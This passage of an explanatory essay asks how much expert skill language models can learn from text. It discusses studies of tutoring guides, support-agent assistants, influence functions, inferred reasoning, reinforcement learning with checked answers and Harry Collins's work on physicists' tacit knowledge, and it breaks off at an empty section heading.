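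They tested the guides by having GPT-4o use each one to reply to 122 mistakes that had not been used to write the guides. Then they gave 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring either one guide or none, and had each person reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for sounding human.

| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap to experts |
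|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Experts' three-step method | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Model's guide, no exchanges | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Model's guide from exchanges | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| Model's guide from exchanges, three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The guide drawn from the exchanges did best in both tests. Novices using it scored slightly higher than the experts, as the negative gap shows, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so their true performance may be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the experts'. The evidence is stronger that they outperformed novices using the experts' method, by about half a point.

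Most of that advantage was in tone. Novices with the guide from the exchanges wrote replies that scored about 0.8 points higher for caring than those of novices with the experts' method, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The same was true of the model's replies. The guide's second step is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is easy to do, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' method, encouragement is only an option in a long list.

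Teachers already know that children like encouragement. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o reply using general tips on correcting students from the websites of two American colleges. Its overall scores did not differ significantly from its scores with the guide drawn from the exchanges. Replies using the tips scored at least as well on caring, while those using the guide scored higher on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. The exchanges therefore seem to have contributed some knowledge specific to maths, but people had already written down the part that gave the guide its advantage over the experts' method.

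The form of the guides may also have mattered. The experts' method classifies errors and strategies, while the model's guide lists things to do. When GPT-4o had the same exchanges but could write only three steps, its guide was no better for novices than the experts' method. This suggests that the experts may have lost points because of how the earlier team organised their answers, not only because they left something out.

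The replies were judged by a model, GPT-4o, which is a weakness, but the team compared its rankings with those of eight people who had experience of maths tutoring. The rankings agreed well for caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well for usefulness (0.54). Other companies' models gave broadly similar results as judges. No child ever received any of these replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the guides helps children learn maths.

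GPT-4o also had more than a record of good tutoring. Each exchange contained a novice's reply and an expert's, labeled as such, and the model was instructed to look at both. Having a novice's attempt at the same problem makes it much easier for a learner to see what the expert adds, and ordinary text rarely comes in such pairs. GPT-4o had also already trained on a vast corpus, and the guide it wrote without the exchanges was about as good as the experts' method.

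Cho and colleagues take their results to support Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. The experts may well have known more than they told the interviewers. But the guide that outscored their method is a short list of rules in plain English, so whatever it added could be stated. The experiment therefore supports the trace view, but not Oakeshott's claim that some practical knowledge can't be put into words at all.

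### Copying the best support agents

The largest study of this kind, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by chat for an American company that sells software to small businesses. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it finding out what was wrong.

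During 2020 and 2021, the company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents could use, change or ignore the suggestions. Its developers had taken GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as how long they took and whether the agent solved the problem. They gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, note that the expert systems of the 1980s, built from interviews with experts, had limited commercial success. This company didn't need to interview its best agents because it already had records of their chats.

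Agents got the assistant at different times, mainly because the two trainers could hold only so many sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in agents' work when they got the assistant with changes over the same months among agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised trial, but the results still held when the researchers used the start date of each agent's team instead of the agent's own.

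With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth didn't become significantly more productive, solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and had slightly less satisfied customers. One would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits, since those agents already had them.

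When the assistant failed for technical reasons, agents who had used it for a few months still finished their chats faster than they had before using it, even though they had no suggestions to copy. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its advice closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored it. Such failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some agents had learned something they could use on their own.

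Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the wording of chats, using a similarity score in which 1 means the same meaning. Low-skilled and high-skilled agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This is a fairly large change, given that an agent's own chats from different months scored only 0.67. The team calls the evidence "only suggestive", since the topics of the chats may also have changed. Agents who get suggestions from the same program will also start to sound alike, whether or not the suggestions resemble the best agents' habits. However, the low-skilled agents' wording changed more than that of the top performers, which gives some support to the view that they were picking up the best agents' habits.

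It is hard to say how much of the 15% came from the records of skilled work. The assistant also gave agents links to the company's technical documents, which contain ordinary stated knowledge. Its developers had separately trained it to prefer empathetic replies, so its tone didn't come only from the best agents. And because the training used outcomes, the assistant learned from more than imitation.

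A more recent experiment suggests that such tools may improve agents' manner more than their ability to solve problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that gave randomly selected agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. These agents had shorter chats and higher customer ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Weaker agents again gained the most, while the best fifth got lower ratings and more of their customers came back.

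Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer in the later stages. They also used it less than others and were more sceptical of its suggestions, so blind trust is an unlikely explanation. The work also differed in that Alibaba's chats were short and followed fairly standard procedures, which may have left less room for better diagnosis.

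Such a tool could eventually make the records it learns from less useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents followed the suggestions more often over time, even though their work got slightly worse. If the best agents stop writing their own replies, future versions of the tool will have fewer new solutions to learn from.

### Which kinds of work leave such records

In all these cases, the text records both the situation and the expert's action. The moves of a chess game so far determine where every piece stands, and the next move is the player's whole response. A chat log contains everything the customer told the agent and everything the agent wrote back. A learner can therefore see much of what the expert was responding to, although a support agent may also look at an account on another screen. Neither record includes the thinking behind a move or reply.

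The records also cover many cases. Karvonen's model learned from 16 million games, and the support study drew on 3 million chats. The tutoring guide needed only 320 exchanges, but GPT-4o had already learned a great deal about children, maths and politeness. When Cho and colleagues gave it only one to three exchanges, replies based on its guides scored about the same as the experts' own or lower. With enough exchanges, the replies scored consistently higher, and adding more made little difference.

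The text, or data that comes with it, also has to distinguish good work from bad, or the learner will pick up both. A chess game has a result, and the support company knew which problems its agents had solved. The tutoring data had the labels "novice" and "expert". A model can do without such labels where mistakes cancel out, as they did among Zhang's weaker players, but a bad habit shared by a whole profession won't cancel out.

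Many kinds of skilled work meet only some of these conditions. A doctor's notes record a decision and often how the patient fared, but only a few words about how the patient looked. Negotiators work in words, but mostly in private meetings, and it may take years to learn whether a deal was good. Cho and colleagues name sales, negotiation and creative work as fields where experts' behaviour may be harder to observe than in maths tutoring. Chess players publish their games, but companies usually keep their chats with customers private, so even good records may never reach a general corpus.

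Plasterers, hairdressers and joiners leave almost no records of this kind. A joiner who rehangs a sticking door may write "eased door, one hour" on the invoice, which leaves out where the door was catching and how much wood had to come off before it closed properly. Better paperwork would capture some of this, but people seldom write down what they decided not to do. An electrician who looks at old wiring and correctly decides to leave it alone may write nothing, whereas a chess player has to move on every turn, so even a quiet waiting move is recorded.

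## Finished texts, hidden working and later training

Mathematicians, programmers and essayists can change nearly everything they write before anyone else reads it, whereas a chess score includes the players' bad moves because nobody can take a move back. A published proof puts its steps in an order that readers can check, which is seldom the order in which the mathematician found them. It leaves out the lemmas that turned out to be false and the time spent on wrong approaches. The mathematician Niels Henrik Abel reportedly complained that Carl Friedrich Gauss was like a fox that wipes out its tracks with its tail. A finished program likewise doesn't show the designs its author gave up on.

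This loss is a problem for the trace view, which relies on practice done in writing. A proof is a piece of mathematics, but it shows only the approach that worked. Much of a mathematician's skill lies in sensing that an approach won't work and choosing what to try next. Most published writing leaves out this kind of working, but some writing keeps it, such as forum threads where people get stuck, the change history of a program, or the transcripts of tutors and support agents.

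Missing steps also make a text harder to learn from. Suppose a web page asks for the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35, and gives only the answer, 324. The omitted working is that (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1 = 35, so *n* is 17 and the larger square is 18². If a model gives "324" a probability of 1/64, its penalty is 6 bits. It could reduce that penalty just as well by memorising the answer as by learning to work it out.

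### Which documents help with a calculation

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which of these two things models do. They used influence functions, the method that Dai and colleagues later applied to grammar. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to delete it, train the model again and see how much less probable the model then finds its answer. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the trained model:

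influence of *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *L*(*x*, θ) is the penalty on document *x*, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer. The symbol ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each adjustable number increases. *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data hold those numbers in place, so dividing ∇*L*(*x*, θ) by *H* estimates how far the document would move them.

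For example, a model might have only one adjustable number. If raising that number lowers the document's penalty at a rate of 3 and raises *f* at a rate of 2, and *H* is 6, the influence is −(2 × −3)/6 = 1. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable.

Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring every pretraining document for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions of kinds it usually got right. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved simple equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

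The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the team found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times in pieces spread over separate documents, and never for the larger. The sample did contain answers outside these top 500 documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, documents with little influence contained an intermediate result.

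The influential documents tended to help with a whole type of problem. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, while a document that helped with one fact mostly didn't help with another. This pattern mostly disappeared when the team repeated the test with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Some of the pattern, though, came from the way the models laid out their steps.

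Some of these documents describe a procedure, such as a multiple-choice question whose correct option was the formula for a slope, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and a short JavaScript function that calculates the slope. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Other influential documents carry out a procedure, for example by working through similar sums with different numbers. In Oakeshott's terms, the formula is technical knowledge and the worked sums are closer to a record of practice. Both kinds were influential, so the results don't show that the models learned the procedure from examples alone.

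These findings count against the idea that models answer such questions by looking up memorised answers. However, anyone can state the whole method for finding a slope in one line, so the experiment has little bearing on know-how that people can't state. The sample could also have missed rare documents that mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The models had also been trained later on example answers, which the team left out of the analysis.

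### Inferring the missing steps

If finished text leaves out the working, one remedy is to guess it and put it back. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They compare their method to how people read a research paper, pausing to work out why the author made each claim.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that each passage in a set of mathematical web pages seemed to assume. For example, where one page included an instruction to shift the data so that its average is zero, GPT-4o-mini added that otherwise the next calculation would reflect the average instead of the spread. The team then trained TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages with these additions, and compared it with copies trained on other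 versions of the text for the same total number of words.

| Training text | Competition problems | School word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| About 17 times as many original pages, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages rephrased by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Pages rephrased with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

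The thoughts helped more than a much larger supply of real pages. But GPT-4o-mini is far better at mathematics than TinyLlama, and some of what it wrote must have come from its own training rather than from the pages. The fairest comparison is with the fourth row, where GPT-4o-mini also supplied reasoning steps. The gain over that version is 6 points on the competition problems and 12.5 on the school ones. Part of the gain depended on where TinyLlama did its reasoning. Special markers separated the thoughts from the pages in the training text, and TinyLlama normally reasoned inside the same markers before answering. When the team made it reason in ordinary text instead, its score on the competition problems fell to 20.3%.

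To rely less on a stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had the small model infer the thoughts itself, in a procedure they call BoLT:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts for a small set of pages. The small model trains on these with each thought placed at random either before its passage, which teaches it to predict text with the help of a thought, or after it, which teaches it to infer the thought from the text.
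2. The model reads new passages and proposes four possible thoughts for each.
3. A program gives every thought a weight and picks one at random, favouring those with higher weights.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the passages with the chosen thoughts, and the process returns to step 2 with this better model.

The weight of a thought *Z* for a passage *X* is

*p*(*Z*) · *p*(*X* | *Z*) / *q*(*Z* | *X*),

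where *p*(*Z*) is how plausible the thought is in itself, *p*(*X* | *Z*) is how probable it makes the passage, and *q*(*Z* | *X*) is how readily the model proposes it. Suppose two thoughts are equally plausible and the model proposes them equally readily, but one gives the passage a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/10. The program will then pick the first five times as often. Dividing by *q* stops a thought from winning merely because the model proposes it all the time.

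Scores on the competition problems rose over three rounds, or four when the team briefly trained each model on similar problems before testing it. The models also outscored models trained on the original pages with the same amount of computation. Considering more candidate thoughts per passage improved the results further. On the school word problems, scores without that brief training fell from round to round but stayed above those of models trained on the original pages. The team suspects that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at ordinary English.

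Later, *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reported gains from adding generated thinking to documents, even when a model was trained from scratch. Ruan and colleagues had found no improvement in predicting ordinary mathematical pages, but *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found better prediction of ordinary text. It also noted the concern that a stronger model's knowledge may leak in through the generated thoughts.

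These experiments show that a learner can get more out of a finished text by reconstructing what lies behind it, as Polanyi's anatomy student had to do with the cross-sections. But the inferred thoughts are tidy derivations, so they restore missing steps but not false starts. The method also rewards thoughts that make the text probable, whether or not the author had them. Nisbett and Wilson found that people explain their own behaviour with plausible causes they haven't observed, and a model may well explain a mathematician's work in the same way. It would be interesting to compare inferred thoughts with an author's real drafts.

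### Practice with checked answers

AI systems have recently solved open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't by itself show how much mathematical skill text contains, because developers also have their models practise. In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less so. Such practice can produce great skill without any text. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go and chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

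Researchers have tried to find out what practice adds by letting the pretrained model try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* would include at least one correct one. For example, if one of ten attempts is correct, pass@5 is 50%.

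An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of *k* matters.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice, pass@1 | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| After practice, pass@1 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Before practice, pass@256 | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| After practice, pass@256 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Practice has made this model twenty times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B.

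Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. After Qwen2.5-7B practised on competition mathematics, its pass@1 on new problems of the same kind rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition, a version that had practised solved 19 at least once, and the pretrained model solved those 19 and four more. They concluded that practice made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't give them new ways of reasoning.

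Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times, the number of attempts the team used there, would hit a given answer about 64% of the time. The team therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In a set of school problems, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by luck. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@*k* gives too much credit for bad reasoning. It counts only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure practice helped at every value of *k*.

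Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the pretrained model may still have lacked the skill. Ryle would not have called a soldier a good shot for hitting the bull's-eye once in 256 tries. The pretrained model produces correct solutions among many wrong ones and often can't reliably identify the correct ones, so someone else has to check them. Text gives it possible solutions, many of them sound, and practice trains it to produce the sound ones reliably. Ryle thought that skill lay largely in knowing which maxim suits the case, so he would probably have counted this as learning a skill.

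Yue and colleagues also compared practice with distillation, in which a model trains on another model's solutions. A Qwen model trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its pretrained version at every value of *k*. This training uses only text, but of a kind people rarely publish, in which the solver writes out its thinking at length. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to write this way partly through practice, so the Qwen model learned from text a skill that had not come from text alone.

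### Cases where practice added something

Yue and colleagues couldn't inspect the text their models had trained on. Several later studies used small artificial tasks so that the researchers knew what the model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, then had it practise problems that required combining two of them. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Training it to predict text containing the same material didn't have this effect and, according to Yuan and colleagues' summary, neither did practice on single operations. They also object that when pass@*k* comparisons find no new skill, it is mainly on tasks the pretrained model already does well.

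Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested that objection by training small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. Practice never raised pass@128 on problems of this length. When the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on problems longer than any in pretraining. They also varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Practice carried the skill over to that setting when it appeared in 1% of the text, even though those examples were all very simple, but not when it appeared in 0.1% or none.

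The clearest case of a model learning a new method is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers invented a code in which certain strings shorten to a single letter, so that "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these. It then had to reduce long strings to one letter, with a limit on how much it could write. On the two hardest levels, the strings were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit, and the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After practice, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a".

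These shortcuts only compress steps the model already knew, and with more room to write it might not have needed them. Practice also didn't reliably produce the shortcuts when the pretraining text rarely showed several shortening steps in a row, even if the text contained just as many shortening steps overall. The team got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits.

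Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model only on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but soon stopped improving, because a successful attempt can contain invalid steps that happen to do no harm, and the model copied those too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that appear mostly in failures. This suggests that a corpus of finished work lacks useful information, because authors publish their successes and throw away the failures that would show which steps mattered. The comparison is imperfect, because a published proof normally has far fewer invalid steps than a lucky attempt by a model.

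Other studies found less evidence that practice produces new methods. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After practice on harder puzzles, models that knew one method levelled off at about 50–60% correct, while those that knew both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which puzzle. None of the models invented a method. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that practice strengthened separate mathematical skills but rarely led to new strategies.

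Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest another explanation for the disagreement. They trained a model from scratch and had copies practise at various stages of pretraining. When a copy practised straight after pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school word problems. When a copy trained on example solutions first, practice raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that training on example solutions causes the narrowing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues also practised straight after pretraining. A model that starts out weak may have more to gain, and 32 attempts may be too few for the pretrained model to catch up.

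### Telling the two sources apart

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before a model practises, how often it produces a complete solution in many attempts and how well it performs each step separately when told which step to do. If complete solutions already turn up, practice will mostly make them more frequent. If the model can do the steps but not combine them, later success on the whole problem is evidence that practice taught it to combine them. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs to learn them from examples first.

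Qu tried this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. All three models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Practice then didn't improve two of the models, which had no successes to learn from. Training one of these two, Qwen3-1.7B, on just 100 examples showing the whole combined task brought its success rate to 6%. That gave it successes to learn from, and practice raised the rate to 45%.

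The third model, Gemma-3-1B, shows that such a test can easily mislead. It improved with practice even without the examples, and Qu later found that it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at the start. Failing in 64 attempts, or even 1,024, doesn't prove that a model can't do something. Testing steps separately can also mislead, because some models used the second operation correctly in whole solutions but failed when asked to do it alone.

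Changing one stage of training while keeping the others fixed therefore gives better evidence than measuring one finished model, which isn't enough on its own. Researchers can test what the text contributes by giving the same practice to models trained on different corpora. Bansal and colleagues added mathematical text to pretraining and found that this increased the gains from practice on competition problems far more than quadrupling the model's size did. To test what practice contributes, researchers can give one copy of a model more text about a task and another copy practice on it, as Yuan and colleagues did.

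Outsiders can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models, because the developers rarely publish the corpus or the pretrained model. The uncertainty about where a model's skill comes from is greatest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check millions of attempts. Skill at writing a letter of condolence has to come from text and from people's ratings of the model's attempts, because no program can check whether such a letter is good.

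## Knowledge passed on in speech among specialists

Specialists settle many things in conversation that they write down only later, or never. A physicist who doubts a surprising result may ask a colleague about it over lunch, and no journal will publish the exchange. Harry Collins, who distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, including one that belongs to communities, has studied since the early 1970s how physicists pass on what they know. He argues that language models miss much of this knowledge because physicists share it by talking in small groups.

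### The TEA laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the highest pressure anyone else had managed. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". At that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly, so the laser uses pulses too short for an arc to form. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built a simple version could build another in a few days.

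Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. Much had been published on the subject by then, but nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even when these included unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at one. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

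*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how some lasers failed because their builders worked from circuit diagrams, which show which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be. The diagrams showed a capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so these builders naturally stood it on the bench, which required a long wire. A longer wire has more inductance, meaning it opposes sudden changes in current more strongly, and this slows the pulse. People who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, so their lasers had a chance of working. The inventor of the raised mounting probably had inductance in mind,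 but others could copy it without knowing why the short wire mattered.

Some physicists kept quiet deliberately. Those who saw other laboratories as rivals admitted to answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. In other cases the successful laboratories didn't know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Yet lasers worked at another laboratory, which had filed the electrodes roughly to shape by hand, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

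Physicists did eventually write such things down. Collins mentions an unusually detailed later article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the article's authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins and Thorne accept that people can make this kind of knowledge explicit, but argue that new experiments keep producing more of it, so the written record always lags behind the newest work. On this account, a bigger corpus would fill old gaps but still lack the know-how from the latest experiments.

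In principle, readers could have learned where to put the capacitor before anyone had explained it. If every laboratory had published measured drawings of its laser and said whether it worked, someone comparing them might have noticed that the working ones had short wires. Physicists rarely published their failures or the exact layout of their equipment, so readers had little to compare. The laser case therefore shows how much the journals of 1970 left out, but not that text could not have held the missing knowledge.

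### Pork fat and patience

In a later case, the text did mention the important details. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny amounts of stretching in space, want mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck. Physicists measure this with a "quality factor". Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that a group at Moscow State University had measured values of up to 400 million for sapphire about 20 years earlier. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. A team at the University of Glasgow passed 100 million in June 1999, after a visit to Moscow and two visits from a Russian physicist.

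To make the measurement, physicists hang a sapphire crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and time how quickly the ringing dies away. If energy leaks into the thread, the reading is too low. The Moscow group's book said that a fatty film, for example of pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and it included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Both details turned out to matter, but the book didn't say how much fat to use, and readers could easily mistake the short thread for a simplification in the drawing.

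In Glasgow, the Russian visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The team started running it behind their ears too, and found by trial and error that only some people had the right kind of skin. They also learned to be patient. Before the visits, they might have accepted a reading after a morning of similar results, but the visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

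An article could have included some of this. Collins suggests that experimenters report how long they took to succeed and how many attempts they still need, so that others know how long to persevere. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 attempts, and later ones took about seven attempts each. Scientific papers usually make the work look effortless, and Collins concedes that admitting this trouble would look like weakness. A corpus of papers therefore gives a poor idea of how hard experiments are, even when experimenters could have described the difficulty.

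### How physicists dismissed a fringe paper

Physicists also have to decide which of the many papers in their field deserve their time. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor, who argued that the standard detector design, which sends laser light through airless tubes, could not detect gravitational waves. One of the physicists called the paper professionally done, with clear figures, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

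Collins and Thorne list eight reasons why the physicists did not take the paper seriously. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author and had never seen a similar article by him, and he had few scientific achievements. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited each other. Something about the paper's style was wrong, and it looked like a typical attack on relativity, which physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins himself added the eighth reason, that the physicists' training had taught them to take airless tubes for granted and to read some journals and ignore others.

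Collins and Thorne argue that such judgements are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists learn to make them mainly by talking within small, closed groups of specialists. Language models don't take part in those conversations. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) contrasts this argument with Budding's view that models can have tacit knowledge, and agrees with Collins and Thorne that collective tacit knowledge belongs to communities. The two views are compatible, since a model could have tacit knowledge of English grammar in Davies's sense while knowing nothing of what physicists say to each other.

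However, several of the eight reasons concern public facts. Anyone with a good database can look up who publishes in a journal, whom they cite and how often other physicists cite them. "I've never heard of him" is informative because a specialist would probably have heard of an important author. An author's absence from a nearly complete collection of the field's papers is informative for the same reason. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in written sources, since it would find little support there for detectors with air in their tubes.

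They object that relying on such statistics would rule out every radical new idea. But the physicists' reasons have the same weakness, and two of the physicists acknowledged that they might be ignoring an unknown genius. Talk may help more with exceptions. When the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed, others were willing to consider it, partly because he had earned their respect.

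Collins and Thorne don't report giving the fringe paper to a model, so they haven't shown that models would judge it differently. A good test would use papers too new for the model's training data to include anyone's opinion of them. It would also need some papers by unknown authors that specialists took seriously, because otherwise a model could reject every paper by an unknown author and still be right most of the time.

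### The Monty Hall experiments

Collins and Thorne tested models on a puzzle named after Monty Hall, an American game-show host. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to door B, because door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, which leaves door B with a two-in-three chance.

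In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT recommended switching doors, even though the contestant could see the car. A year or so later, it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed Fraser's version online by then, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. They think models seem to get cleverer at such puzzles because people have written more about them, and that models will fail again on a new puzzle.

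Collins and Thorne tested this in April 2025 with a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended switching doors to improve the chance of winning the car, and those that mentioned the apocalypse treated it as irrelevant. Fourteen people also replied, but Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no explanation and two who got caught up in disputing the original solution. The other ten all considered that survivors might prefer a goat, which provides milk and meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with door A, which hides one with a probability of two thirds, or ask for the goat behind door C if the host allows it.

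The difference is striking, but the people and the models weren't tested in the same way. Collins and Thorne had explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking about the apocalypse. Under Grice's maxims, someone who hears a puzzle repeated with one detail added will assume that the detail matters. The models received only the new version, which looks like the famous puzzle with some incidental detail. The 20 models also included six versions of ChatGPT and four of Google's Gemini, so their answers were not fully independent. Collins and Thorne also left out the two bare answers, which may have come from people who hadn't thought of the goat.

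They predict that models will handle the apocalypse within a year or two, once people have discussed it. That improvement would be weak evidence for their explanation, since better reasoning would also produce it. Another of Collins's trials is more useful. After ChatGPT had mastered the version with glass doors, he made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way in. Probably no one had published that version, yet ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

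Keeping the text the same and changing the model would give better evidence. Liu and colleagues' study of object colours came close to this, because the larger GPT-3 models did much better on the colours than smaller ones trained on the same kind of text. Practice with checked answers can also improve a model without new human writing. Collins and Thorne accept that size and training methods matter, and limit their claim to certain sudden improvements. They may often be right about those, particularly with famous puzzles.

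More writing about a problem can make models worse at variations of it. Collins and Thorne cite a trial in which someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had spent a day in a box with a radioactive isotope. The model gave a 50% chance that the cat was alive, which is the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

### A question nobody had answered

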